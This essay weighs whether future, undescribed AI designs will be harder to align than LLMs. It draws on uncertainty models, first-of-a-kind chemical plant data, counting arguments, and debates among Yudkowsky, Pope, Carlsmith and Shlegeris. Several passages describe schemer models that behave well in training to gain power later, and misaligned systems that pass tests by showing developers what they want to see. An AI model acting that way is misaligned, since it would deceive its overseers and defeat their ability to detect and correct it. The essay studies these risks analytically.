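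Past failures also rule out the easy end of the range. If people have spent z units of work on a problem without solving it, and would have recognised a solution, its difficulty must exceed z. Nobody has tried to align a design that nobody has described, so it could still turn out to be easy. In the invented example, 100 units of unsuccessful work would narrow the LLM's range from 10–100,000 to 100–100,000. The chance that it needs more than 10,000 units in total would rise from 25% to 33%. In this model, a design may look easier simply because no one has worked on it. The effect is probably weaker in practice, since researchers usually learn more from their work than that the problem is still unsolved. Cotton-Barratt makes this point about fusion, where people can see that an extra $100 today won't solve the problem today.

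### The comparison with climate change

A similar argument about climate change has a less ambiguous result. The economist Martin Weitzman in 2009, and Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues in 2014, argued that uncertainty about warming is a reason to expect more damage from it. The argument works if each additional degree does more damage than the last. For example, if damage equals the square of the warming in degrees, three degrees causes 9 units of damage, whereas an even chance of one degree or five causes an average of 13.

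With this damage function, widening the range adds the same amount to expected damage wherever the range is centred, so people who expect a lot of warming have as much reason to worry about uncertainty as people who expect little. Weitzman argued that if extreme warming is not improbable enough, expected damage can grow without limit, and a small chance of an enormous loss can then dominate the calculation.

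The climate argument only partly applies to alignment, because climate damage can keep growing but the probability of failure cannot exceed 1. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an unknown design needs a thousand times as much work as an LLM, and a 99% chance that it needs the same amount. Its expected difficulty is about eleven times the LLM's, but the risk of failure rises by at most one percentage point. Once failure is nearly certain, extra difficulty barely changes the risk. The argument does apply where the risk function curves upward, so it supports extra caution for people who expect preparation to be ahead of difficulty.

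This view would apply more fully if failures also did more harm as difficulty increased. A design that is slightly too hard to align might produce an AI system that developers can still correct, while one that is far too hard might produce a system they can't stop. Expected harm could then keep rising after the probability of failure had levelled off. If every failure were equally bad, expected harm would be proportional to the probability of failure and would level off with it.

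### What a wider range does to the value of preparation

A wider range also changes how much good extra preparation does. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) develops a "hidden-difficulty model", based on a note by Cotton-Barratt, for outcomes whose underlying chance is very uncertain. Its example is a campaign for a bill in a city council. In one case, the councillors are undecided and the vote could go either way. In the other, the mayor has already made up their mind and most councillors will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know which side the mayor is on. The bill has an even chance in both cases, but lobbying the councillors would probably achieve less in the second.

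In the model, a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds) by a fixed amount α. If p is the underlying chance of success and p̄ is its average, a small unit of effort raises the chance of success on average by

α × [p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of p]

For a given average chance of success, uncertainty about the underlying chance always makes effort less effective. Forethought applies this mainly to the chance that humanity achieves a very good future if it survives. By the essay's estimates, wide uncertainty reduces the effect of work on that goal by about 60%. Forethought expects a smaller reduction for work on survival, though it considers it possible that survival is nearly assured or nearly hopeless. The risks of AI takeover might be as easy to avert as the millennium bug, or superintelligent AI might doom humanity no matter who builds it.

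For alignment, whether uncertainty makes preparation more or less effective depends on what is held constant. In the earlier example, the optimist's risk was 25.1% when d was equally likely to be −6 or 0, and an extra tenth of a unit of preparation would lower it by about 1.3 percentage points. If the optimist faced a single known design with the same 25.1% risk, that preparation would lower it by about 1.8 points. So at a given level of risk, uncertainty makes preparation less effective, as Forethought found. But the known design at −3, the average of d, had a risk of only 4.7%, and the same preparation would lower that by only about 0.4 points. With the average of d held constant, the wider range makes preparation about three times as effective.

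This second comparison seems closer to the question about later designs, which is what happens when the range widens around the same expected difficulty. The figures are the same for the pessimist, who starts at +3 and then faces an even chance of 0 or +6. In both cases, about 99% of the benefit comes from the possibility that d is 0, where success and failure are equally likely. That is the harder possibility for the optimist and the easier one for the pessimist.

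Forethought's model assumes that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds equally in every case, though the essay warns that this often isn't true. It may well be false for unknown designs. Paleka worried that interpretability methods developed for transformers might fail on another architecture. If those methods failed on the harder design, the optimist could do much more interpretability research and barely reduce the risk.

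## The view that surprises in new technology are usually unwelcome

The first version of a new machine often costs more and works less well than its builders expected. This seems to count against the assumption that good and bad surprises about a new AI design will balance out, which people make when they leave their average estimate of alignment difficulty unchanged. If alignment follows the same pattern, people should expect an unfamiliar design to be harder to align even before they know anything specific about it.

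### The rocket argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued along these lines on the Bankless podcast in 2023. He said that he was certainly wrong about something, but that people who expect alignment to be easy need him to be wrong in a way that makes the problem easier. He compared this to building a rocket for the first time. A mistake by the builder would be no surprise, but it would be surprising if the mistake let the rocket "go twice as high, on half the fuel" and made it easier to steer than the builder had feared.

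The argument depends on mistakes being mostly bad. The obvious reason to expect this is that a rocket has to meet many conditions at once. The engines must give enough thrust, the tanks must withstand the pressure and the guidance system must keep the rocket on course. A random departure from a plan that meets them all is more likely to break one of them than to improve the whole. A remark published with *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* makes the same point about engineering in general. Even if a problem is weirder than expected, "almost all sets of actions still don't lead to the outcomes you want".

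Suppose a machine has five parts and performs only as well as its worst part. Each part is equally likely to turn out 10% better or 10% worse than planned, independently of the others. The machine beats the plan only if all five parts do, which has a chance of 1 in 32, or about 3%. Otherwise it falls 10% short. Its average performance is therefore about 91% of the plan, even though the surprises about each part average zero.

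If the five parts were instead five ways of doing the same job, and the builders could use whichever turned out best, the machine would beat the plan about 97% of the time and average about 109% of the planned performance. So the rocket argument is strongest if aligning a new design means meeting many separate requirements with few alternatives for each.

The argument also assumes that the plan would work if everything in it were correct. A random change can easily ruin a good plan, but it can't do much harm to one that was going to fail anyway.

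### Whose mistake it is

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom from AI at around 5%, replied to the interview in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He sees two ways to read the rocket remark. If it is about optimists, he dislikes the comparison with rockets but agrees that someone who thinks the evidence points to alignment being easy should expect it to be harder after learning they are wrong about something.

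But Pope thinks Yudkowsky was talking about his own mistakes, and on that reading he calls the argument an extremely serious error. Yudkowsky has many specific reasons for expecting alignment to fail, and if one of them is wrong, the case for failure becomes weaker. Pope compares him to an outside commentator who explains why a rocket will never fly. If the commentator is wrong about how rockets work, a successful flight becomes more likely, whereas a mistake by the engineer building the rocket would make it less likely.

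Pope could imagine Yudkowsky's remark making sense only if Yudkowsky had started with a prior chance of survival of about one in a million, then found enough encouraging evidence to raise it to one in ten thousand. Discovering a mistake in that evidence would move him back towards the lower figure. Pope doesn't believe this is Yudkowsky's view, but it may be closer than Pope allows, since the idea that almost everything people could try would fail is a claim about the prior. That claim needs support beyond the fact that Yudkowsky must be wrong about something.

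In the comments on Pope's post, Steven Byrnes agreed that the rocket is a bad analogy. To judge in advance how hard a technical problem is, people have to think of both what could go wrong and how to fix it. They might foresee, for example, that the heat of re-entry will destroy a spacecraft, without realising that someone could invent better heat-resistant tiles. Byrnes thinks people fairly often notice a problem but overlook a clever solution, which makes them too pessimistic. Cowen's point that disasters are easier to imagine than good outcomes suggests the same bias.

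In the five-part example, missing a solution means overlooking another way to make a part. If the builders have two independent ways of making each part and can use the better one, the chance that the machine beats the plan rises from 3% to 24%. With three ways, it rises to 51%, and average performance is almost exactly what they planned. An assessor who lists the five requirements but thinks of only one way to meet each will expect a disappointment that probably won't happen.

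Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky was instead claiming that builders rarely solve a technical problem by accident without noticing. Thomas Edison, for instance, would hardly have picked tungsten for his light bulb filaments without thinking hard about it, and tungsten took decades to replace the material he used. But the commenter accepted that outside observers quite often overestimate difficulty, and wished Yudkowsky had said which kind of expertise matters. If it is skill at making AI systems capable, the developers are the builders and Yudkowsky is an outsider. If it is skill at getting AI systems to do what people want, he has a better claim to be the expert, and the developers could be the ones who overlook problems.

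### Surprises relative to a plan

Whether a surprise is unwelcome depends on what people expected. The five-part machine usually disappoints someone who believes the plan. Someone who understands why such machines fall short will forecast 91% of the planned performance and be right on average. Yudkowsky's own rule about expected evidence requires this adjustment, and people who have already made it have no reason to adjust further for surprises.

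The rocket argument is therefore a good criticism of a builder's plan, but it gives little reason to raise an estimate that already allows for unpleasant surprises. Nobody has a plan for aligning a design that nobody has described, so any estimate of its difficulty must be based on something else. Whether to raise that estimate depends on what it already takes into account.

If the estimate comes from a broad record of how much work new technologies have taken, it already includes the work that went into problems their builders failed to foresee, so adding an extra amount for surprises would count those problems twice. The case is less clear if people instead borrow their estimate for LLMs. That estimate probably includes problems that researchers discovered only after work on LLMs began. A new design may not have those problems, but it may have others that nobody has found yet. The rocket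 argument gives no reason to think the new problems will be worse than the old ones.

A new design can also be harder to align than its developers expected but still easier to align than an LLM. Suppose an LLM takes 40 units of work to align, and developers expect a new design to take 15. If it takes 30, that is twice what they planned for but still less than the LLM took.

### First-of-a-kind chemical plants

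In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981), Merrow, Phillips and Myers measured how far plants using new technology exceeded their cost estimates and fell short of their planned performance. They did the study at the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Energy, when cost estimates for synthetic fuel plants kept rising. Oil, chemical and mineral companies gave them detailed records on 44 plants in the United States and Canada. Most included at least one process step that no one had used commercially before.

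The study compared cost estimates with the final cost for 40 of the plants, after removing the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and decisions to change what a plant would produce. The earliest estimates averaged 49% of the final cost. The average was 78% for preliminary estimates, which firms use for their first full review of a project's economics, and 93% for estimates made when the engineering design was nearly complete. The 106 estimates ranged from less than 20% of the final cost to about 10% above it, although firms usually assumed that errors would be symmetrical, at about 40% in either direction for the earliest estimates.

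This happened because engineers kept discovering problems. According to Merrow and colleagues, the design changes that follow almost always raise the cost. A plant might need an extra unit to remove impurities, for example, or more expensive materials that resist corrosion. Estimators couldn't include the cost of equipment that nobody yet knew the plant would need.

Unproven technology made the errors larger. For each additional 10% of a plant's estimated cost that went into commercially untried steps, the estimate covered about three percentage points less of the final cost. Vague plans also made the errors larger, especially for processes still in research and development. For a plant of average complexity with no site chosen and no engineering done, the study's equation predicts an estimate of about 78% of the final cost if the plant uses only proven technology and has no trouble with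 impurities. The figure drops to about 39% if the process is still in development, half the estimated cost is in untried steps, and the plant has average trouble with impurities. So people should expect even a familiar kind of plant to cost more than the first estimate, and an unfamiliar one to exceed it by much more.

New plants also produced less than their designers intended. Firms usually assumed that a plant would run at 85 to 95% of its design capacity. In the second six months after start-up, the nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, while those with at least one new step averaged 66%.

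These results partly support the idea that machines disappoint because they have to meet many conditions at once. The number of new steps in a plant predicted its performance much better than the proportion of steps that were new. The researchers think this is because the steps are linked, so each untried step adds another chance of a failure that stops everything. But once they had allowed for the number of new steps and a few other factors, the total number of steps made no difference, so having many conditions to meet caused little trouble if people had met each of them before. Counting new combinations of proven steps didn't improve the predictions either. If the same were true of AI designs, a later system that rearranged familiar components would be less worrying than one with several components nobody had used before.

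The disappointments were also fairly predictable. The equation accounted for 83% of the variance in the cost errors, using characteristics that firms could assess early in a project. *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) explained how to apply the results to other first-of-a-kind plants. Some firms already made allowances, either by informally raising the expected cost or by requiring a yearly return of 25 to 40% from any plant with unproven technology. Merrow and colleagues found that simple corrections helped remove the bias but didn't address the wide variation between plants. They also warned users of the equation to check whether an estimate already included such an allowance, to avoid adding it twice.

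The study compares each plant's cost with its own estimate, so it does not show that new technology is more expensive than old technology. The researchers say that an innovative plant whose costs grow a lot may still be considerably cheaper than what it replaces. The sample may also exaggerate the bias in estimates generally, because it contains only plants that firms went on to build, and a firm is more likely to build a plant if its estimate is too low. Similarly, AI developers who compare several designs and choose the one that looks easiest to align may partly be choosing the one whose difficulty they have most underestimated.

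### Solar power

The fall in the cost of solar power was a welcome surprise. In a 2022 article in the journal *Joule*, Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, that rate cuts costs by about 80%, compared with about 23% at the average projected rate.

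In the RAND study, the firms building the plants or their contractors made the estimates, whereas people modelling the whole energy system made the solar projections. That fits the suggestion that builders tend to be too optimistic and outsiders too pessimistic, although two cases can't establish it. The cases also differ in that the chemical plants were mostly the first of their kind, while manufacturers had been making solar panels for decades and could improve them with each new batch. Merrow and colleagues expected later plants to perform much better than the first, provided firms waited to see how the first one ran, passed on what they learned and avoided adding untested features.

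The first general AI of a new design seems more like the first chemical plant than like a solar panel from 2020, which followed decades of improvement. Aligning later systems of the same design might quickly become easier if developers can correct the first one's failures and try again, but they won't get that chance if the first serious failure is irreversible.

Developers can practise on smaller systems first, but this may not help as much as they hope. Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between building a pilot plant and how accurate the cost estimates were or how well the full-sized plant worked, though gaps in their data made this hard to check. They counted a technology as proven only after someone had used it at commercial scale. Their data came from chemical plants, so it doesn't show whether small AI systems are better guides to large ones.

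### Whether AI designs behave like rockets

Pope argues that machine learning doesn't resemble rocket science in the way Yudkowsky's argument requires. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer and lose little performance. They can double the size of a model or its training data without adjusting anything else, and training usually still works. By contrast, a rocket would explode if its builders randomly doubled the size of its fuel tanks. Neural networks seem to tolerate many departures from the plan, which weakens the premise that surprises are usually unwelcome for any later design based on them. An unknown design might not share this tolerance.

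One of Yudkowsky's own examples turned out to count against him. He told the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that he didn't expect a complicated alignment scheme to work on the first try. In a world where it did, he wrote, generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method for training AI systems to produce images, would have worked on the first try too. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they did, after less than a day's work. Pope concludes that Yudkowsky's sense of how hard machine-learning research is may be unreliable. But one example is weak evidence, and this one concerns capability. An unexpectedly capable design could pleasantly surprise its developers and still be bad for alignment if it left them less time to prepare.

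Pope also gives some evidence for the premise. He lists eleven other things researchers have tried to get better performance from AI, including using simulated evolution to find new architectures and letting networks edit their own weights. He says most of them don't work very well. But developers abandon designs that perform poorly, so the design that produces general AI will be one of the exceptions.

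An AI design's alignment may not have been tested the way its capability has. A chemical plant that performs badly produces too little, and its owners notice within months. But an AI system might do its tasks well and still not pursue what its developers intend. If developers can detect this reliably, they can reject badly aligned designs as they reject weak ones. Otherwise, they will tend to remove bad surprises about capability but keep those about alignment. The rocket argument is stronger in that case, though it applies to LLMs as well as to later designs.

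People loosely plan to align later designs by reusing the methods they developed for LLMs. Pope expected this to go fairly well, with any problems being "ordinary engineering challenges". He thought developers could apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, to architectures found by simulated evolution. The RAND results suggest some caution, since a method that works on one design is still unproven on another. But as with Paleka's worry about interpretability, methods that didn't work on a new design would leave developers less prepared without making the design itself harder to align.

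## Whether a probability can be assigned to designs nobody has described

Any estimate for a design nobody has described has to start from a prior, and some people try to get that prior from ignorance alone. The best-known method is the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some.

### Dividing up the possibilities

The principle of indifference gives the right answer for a die, which lands on each of its six faces about a sixth of the time. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that dice behave this way only because people build them to. A die in the air can turn to any angle, and someone who treated all angles as equally likely would expect dice to come to rest balanced on a corner.

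If every possibility for an unknown AI design is treated as equally likely, the chance of alignment depends on how people divide the possibilities. If the only two are "aligned" and "not aligned", each gets 50%. If every goal the system might end up with counts as a separate possibility, failure gets nearly all the probability. For example, if there were a million possible goals and ten of them fit what the developers intend, the chance of alignment would be 1 in 100,000.

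Comparisons of difficulty have the same problem. An unknown design could be harder to align than an LLM, easier, or about the same, and treating these as equally likely gives each a probability of one third. But splitting "harder" into "somewhat harder" and "much harder" makes four possibilities, which raises the probability of a harder design to one half even though nobody has learned anything about the design.

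*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong essay from May 2026, compares this problem to Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle so that all three corners lie on the circle. A chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle, is then drawn at random. The puzzle is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Someone who picks both ends of the chord at random gets 1/3. If one end is at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the third of the circle between the other two corners.
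- Someone who picks a random point along a radius, and draws the chord through it at right angles, gets 1/2. The point has to lie in the half of the radius nearer the centre.
- Someone who picks the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle gets 1/4. The midpoint has to lie within a smaller circle that has a quarter of the area.

Each method treats different things as equally likely, so the puzzle has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The essay argues that the same is true of a future AI system's goals, and that people should debate the process that will produce them.

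### The counting argument

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a vast space of possible minds in which humans, who all share one brain architecture, take up a tiny dot. He wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. This suggests a counting argument similar to the one Mowshowitz put to Cowen. Most possible minds do not share human aims, so a mind we know nothing else about probably doesn't share them either. If that is right, an unknown design will probably produce a system that pursues something its developers never intended.

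Yudkowsky himself drew a more cautious conclusion in 2008, that people should resist generalising about minds as a whole. He considered only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. A claim that all of them do something has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them does it has as many chances to be true. The counting argument needs a further claim about what most minds are like.

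The meaning of "most" is also unclear here. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many. If there are infinitely many aligned minds and infinitely many misaligned ones, counting can't show which kind is more common. Similarly, someone can list the whole numbers with two odd numbers for every even one, or two even numbers for every odd one, and never run out of either. To say that most minds are misaligned, people need a measure, which is a rule that gives each part of the space of minds a weight. Using those weights as probabilities amounts to choosing a prior.

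Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a narrower counting argument about schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. If a model performs well because its goal is what training rewards, or something very close to it, that goal has to be fairly specific. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training could help with all of them. In that sense, more of the models that perform well are schemers.

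Carlsmith describes a "strict counting argument", which concludes that training will probably produce a schemer because schemers far outnumber the other models that perform well. That would follow if training were equally likely to pick any model that performs well, but he sees no good reason to assume this. He gives the example of guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants may hardly matter, and someone who doesn't know his taste might give the two cuisines closer odds than ten to one.

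Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, which says that because a model could become a schemer in many different ways, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training won't select one. The number of ways still matters a little, since he wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, but says it is the one that moves him. He estimated about a 25% chance of scheming in a somewhat better-than-human model with coherent goals and an understanding of its situation, trained by the basic methods of the time.

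Carlsmith's main worry about counting is that it ignores how strongly a process can select. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but people build cars all the time, an example he credits to Ben Garfinkel. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the network in many small steps to improve its performance. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step can at least halve the set of possible goals, 100 extra steps are enough to offset that ratio. Carlsmith made up the ratio, but he understands that training a very large model may take more than a million steps. A huge number of bad possibilities is therefore not very worrying by itself, and it matters more whether the selection favours good ones.

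### The comparison with overfitting

Belrose and Pope reject both versions because a similar counting argument would falsely imply that neural networks will overfit, meaning that they do well on their training examples but fail on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that overfits can give almost any answers to new questions, while one that generalises has to give the right ones.

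Addition of four-digit numbers is an example. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on only 992 problems. If a rule can give any of the possible sums for the remaining pairs, the number of rules that fit all 992 problems has more than 430 million digits. The share of those rules that would get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to calculate. The network still learned to add. Other researchers rewarded failure on a separate set of examples and produced networks that overfit badly. Those networks had settings close to the ones that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training avoided them.

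Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible outcomes is no evidence of which one training will produce. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That is at least 250 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, although his covers a more specific kind of model.

A commenter on their essay objected that scheming differs from overfitting because new examples expose an overfitted network, whereas a capable schemer would answer them correctly to serve its goal. Another commenter cited an experiment with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The system learned to go right instead of looking for the coin, but moving the coin in a few per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. This suggests that simple systems learn the intended goal more readily than a count would predict. It is weaker evidence about systems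 that understand they are being tested, such as the schemers in the first commenter's objection.

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith distinguishes arguments that try to stay agnostic about which goals training favours from arguments that make a specific claim about it. He puts the hazy argument in the first group. He thinks someone who knew nothing about how networks learn could reasonably have given overfitting a high probability, and that finding out it doesn't happen need not settle the question about scheming. Similarly, if Bob went golfing in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses, that would show he likes golf, but it wouldn't show where he eats.

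Belrose and Pope's evidence comes from neural networks, which matters more for an unknown design than for an LLM. If a later design is another neural network trained by gradient descent, much of that evidence probably still applies. If it learns in some other way, researchers are back where they were before they knew whether large networks would generalise. Belrose and Pope have shown that counting is an unreliable guide, but not that a different kind of design would be safe.

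Pessimists who rely on counting arguments have the opposite problem, because those arguments also apply to LLMs. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the book's central thesis as a claim about AI systems trained by methods like today's. If those methods already produce minds with alien aims, a change of method can add less to the expected difficulty of alignment.

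A counting argument could still make unknown designs look worse than LLMs if LLMs now have better odds of being friendly than a random network does. A commenter on the 2026 essay, giving numbers meant only as an illustration, called the odds against a random neural network being friendly astronomical, but put the chance of friendliness at about 20% for a system built on a pretrained model and perhaps 50% after further training. On this view, an unknown design starts without either improvement, though its developers would presumably select and train it too.

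### What developers select for

A commenter on the LessWrong post *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* (MinibearRex, 2012) suggested considering only the AI that human civilisation could practically discover or invent in the near term. This set is far smaller than the space of all possible minds, and developers' choices narrow it further.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* makes a comparison with biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs. Most would produce blobs of brain. Yet it turned out not to be very hard for a selection process to favour legs. The paper adds that nobody really knows how hard it is to create a process that favours AI systems that don't kill people. Legs help an animal survive, but alignment helps a design get chosen only if developers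 can detect it or if misaligned systems are less useful to them.

Misaligned systems would often be less useful. Developers will fix or drop an assistant that ignores or misunderstands requests. Belrose and Pope say that deep learning has a strong bias towards generalising as humans want, since it wouldn't be economically useful otherwise. But usefulness can also favour traits that make misalignment more dangerous. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the economic value of goal-directed behaviour as one reason to expect superhuman systems to have goals. A customer who wants a system to run a business for a year wants it to keep working towards an aim despite obstacles, and that persistence would make a system with the wrong aim more dangerous.

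How much selection helps depends on how differently aligned and misaligned systems perform, and a large difference can quickly overcome a very bad starting ratio. In an invented example, one design in 1,000 is aligned, and developers keep only the designs that pass a usefulness test. Half of the aligned designs pass, as do 1% of the misaligned ones, so about 4.8% of the remaining designs are aligned. A second test with the same pass rates, independent of the first, would raise this to about 71%, and a third to about 99%.

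The tests may not be independent, though. If the misaligned systems that pass the first test do so because they understand what developers want to see, they may pass the others for the same reason, and the share of aligned designs would stay near 4.8%. If misaligned systems were as likely as aligned ones to pass the first test, the share would stay at 0.1%.

Selecting AI designs for usefulness partly selects for alignment, but this gives no reason to expect unknown designs to be easier or harder to align than LLMs unless one kind is easier to test than the other.

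### The 50% rule

Scott Alexander's rule avoids counting goals. On Astral Codex Ten, he asks "are bloxors greeblic?", using two made-up words. Someone who knows nothing about them has no reason to lean towards yes or no, so they should say 50%.

The rule can make a late arrival look better or worse, depending on the risk from known designs. Let s be the probability that general AI comes from an unknown design. Then

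total risk = (1 − s) × risk for known designs + s × risk for unknown designs

Suppose known designs have a 10% risk of failure and the rule assigns 50% to unknown ones. If s, the probability of an unknown design, is 10%, the total risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. If a delay raises s to 70%, the total is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50% = 38%. If known designs instead have a 90% risk, the same delay lowers the total from 86% to 62%. Someone who puts the risk for known designs at 50% would have no reason to change their estimate.

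A symmetrical spread in difficulty with an S-shaped risk function also moves the risk towards 50%. But the 50% rule gives unknown designs the same risk whatever people believe about LLMs, so it treats everything learned from LLMs as irrelevant to those designs. That is a strong assumption, because the same companies might build them for the same customers.

People also know more about "the next design will fail to be aligned" than about bloxors. They know what failure means and that the design must be capable enough to count as general AI. Alexander would use 50% only when he had no similar cases to compare with. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he suspects that it doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer.

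The probability the rule gives also depends on how people phrase the question. Suppose alignment succeeds only if three independent things go right, and someone knows nothing about any of them. Giving each a 50% chance makes the chance of success 12.5%, but applying the rule directly to success makes it 50%. A commenter on the 2026 essay asked its author whether we should be "50/50" on a superintelligence spending its time building cat-girls. The author said no. If the system could do only one such activity, giving each a 50% chance would soon make the probabilities add up to more than 100%.

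People with the same information about unknown designs can reach very different estimates of their risk. In the illustration with a 10% risk for known designs, someone who counts possible goals might put the risk for unknown designs close to 100%, which makes the total risk after the delay about 73%. Someone who compares AI with past inventions might put it close to 0%, which makes the total about 3%. The 50% rule gives a total of 38%.

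### Using a range of probabilities

Some people conclude that no single prior is defensible. The economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes a case where people know an action could have any of five bad outcomes but know little or nothing about how likely each is. The article mentions AI as a possible example.

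A person can use every prior they consider reasonable, rather than just one, and report the lowest and highest results. Researchers call this approach imprecise probability. The table continues the illustration, with known designs at a 10% risk and different priors for unknown ones.

| Risk for unknown designs | Total risk if their share is 10% | Total risk if their share is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
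| 20% | 11% | 17% |
| 50% | 14% | 38% |
| 80% | 17% | 59% |
| 95% | 18.5% | 69.5% |

If the reasonable priors run from 20% to 80%, the total risk after a delay could be anywhere from 17% to 59%, but the delay raises the risk under every one of those priors, by 6 to 42 percentage points. If the priors run from 5% to 95%, the delay could raise or lower the risk. So people who refuse to choose a single prior can still say whether unknown designs raise the risk, if they can argue that the whole range lies above the risk for known designs, or below it.

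The usual objection is that people reveal their probabilities when they bet. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* imagined a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. The commenter said that taking the bet implies a probability distribution, but it implies only that the bettor puts the chance of survival above about one in 100 billion. The essay's author agreed that bets reveal something, and suggested that a person might refuse bets near even odds and accept more of them as the odds move further from even. Someone whose probability of failure ranges from 20% to 80% would pay up to $20 for a ticket worth $100 if alignment fails, and would sell one for no less than $80. At prices in between, they would neither buy nor sell.

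A range of probabilities can narrow as evidence comes in. If a test result is 50 times as likely from an aligned design as from a misaligned one, a chance of alignment between 20% and 80% becomes one between about 93% and 99.5%. But people who avoid an arbitrary prior by starting with every probability from 0% to 100% can't learn from this test or any other inconclusive one, because they will still have nearly the whole range afterward.

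### Ngo's Knightian norms

Not knowing an outcome's probability is different from being unable to imagine the outcome. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), Richard Ngo imagines someone 200 years ago trying to predict whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. They could have considered every science they knew of and every future one they could think of, and still have missed computer science. They might have allowed for sciences they couldn't predict, but only by reasoning about their own ignorance. People trying to predict later AI designs may face the same problem.

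Ngo contrasts two norms for reporting beliefs about unprecedented events. Under inside-view norms, people report what their own model of the world implies. Under Knightian norms, they first adjust for flaws or gaps in the model that they can't identify. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens cooperating might still put the chance at 10, 20 or 30%, because they don't fully trust their imagination. If one person says "90%" under the first norm and another interprets it under the second, they may argue about whether anyone can be so confident instead of discussing the reasons for the estimate.

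Ngo thinks the best format for stating a belief is probably "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty". He admits that he and others often add the Z% to "false" when they think the other side has the burden of proof, and he calls this unprincipled. Suppose someone gives an unknown design a 30% chance of being aligned and a 30% chance of not being aligned, and can't assign the remaining 40%. The risk of misalignment is 30% if the 40% is counted as aligned and 70% if it is counted as not aligned. Cowen's agnosticism about AI catastrophe resembles the first choice, and a demand that developers prove every new design safe resembles the second.

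Ngo would estimate the size of the unassigned share from the kind of evidence behind the model, such as how long someone has thought about the subject and how many of their predictions have come true. By that standard, the share should be larger for a design from 2045 than for the next LLM. A larger share widens the range but doesn't show where the extra probability should go.

A commenter on Ngo's post found it hard to predict when or how general AI would arrive, and was more pessimistic for that reason. The commenter wrote that it seems hard to align a system if people can't predict even basic things about it, such as when it will become aware of its situation. This is a better argument than any based on counting possible minds, but it is more about how well people can prepare now than about how hard alignment will be, since a design that surprises people today can be well understood by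 the time its developers have to align it.

### Planning for the worst case

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* notes that people who can't assign probabilities may be tempted to use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. It warns that the rule has serious problems. For unknown designs, one problem is that the rule may not favor any research plan, because every plan has the same worst outcome if the worst case is a design that nobody can align.

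Buck Shlegeris defends a more limited use of worst cases in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). He credits Mary Phuong with distinguishing two questions: when people should believe that things will go badly, and when they should focus on cases where things go badly. Someone can focus on those cases without believing that they will happen.

Cryptographers routinely design codes on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message, although most messages have no eavesdropper. A code that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Shlegeris gives a similar example from alignment, in which researchers developing some training methods assume that they will have no interpretability tools. They don't expect this to be true, but they want a method that doesn't depend on such tools. People preparing for an unknown design could make the same assumption even if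 they thought that today's tools would probably work on it.

Shlegeris thinks people should expect the worst when something is working against them. If a misaligned AI system is looking for a harmful action that its human reviewers will miss, it will probably find one, however rare such actions are. But gradient descent doesn't search for misaligned systems. If half of the systems it might find are aligned, he says, the chance of survival is one half. The risk at that stage therefore depends on how common misaligned systems are. He noticed that he had been confusing the two situations.

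The same distinction applies to a change of design. Once a system exists, its developers should test it as though it might be trying to deceive them. But no one is deliberately searching for the design that is hardest to align, so the mere possibility of a terrible design is no reason to expect one.

Many unlikely failures can together pose a substantial risk. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI system's training data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 0.5% chance of happening and that they are independent. The chance that at least one happens is then about 39%. This is a reason to expect trouble as well as to prepare for it, but only if people can defend the individual probabilities, which is hard for a design they can't describe.

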